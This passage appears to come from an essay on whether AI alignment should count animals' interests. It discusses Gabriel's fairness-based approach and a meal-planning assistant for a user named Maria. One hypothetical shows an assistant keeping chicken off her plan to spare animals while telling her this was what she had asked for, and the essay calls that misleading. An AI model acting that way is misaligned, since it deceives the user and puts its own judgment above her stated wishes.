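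Even if they did, they would learn only what Maria thinks. If it is wrong to keep a pig in a crate where it can't turn round, it is wrong whether she wants ham, wants to stop wanting ham or has never thought about it. A system that counted the pig only when people like Maria cared about it would make the pig's moral claims depend on their wishes.

Gabriel notes that if AI systems serve people's interests, someone still has to decide whether animals' interests count too. He thinks one advantage of basing alignment on moral values is that it can take account of animal welfare. But people disagree about those values, and he argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. This is a sensible way to avoid imposing one group's morality on everyone, but animals can't object to a principle, so their interests depend on the people who take part.

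Maria's interests can also conflict with those of animals. An assistant could lower the saturated fat in her dinners by replacing beef with chicken, which might be good for her heart but would kill many more animals. If it kept chicken off her plan to spare the birds, and told her that this was what she had asked for, it would mislead her about her own request. If its developers think animals' interests matter, they could have it tell her that chicken would suit her cholesterol but kill more animals, and offer her a bean dish that is low in saturated fat and contains no meat.
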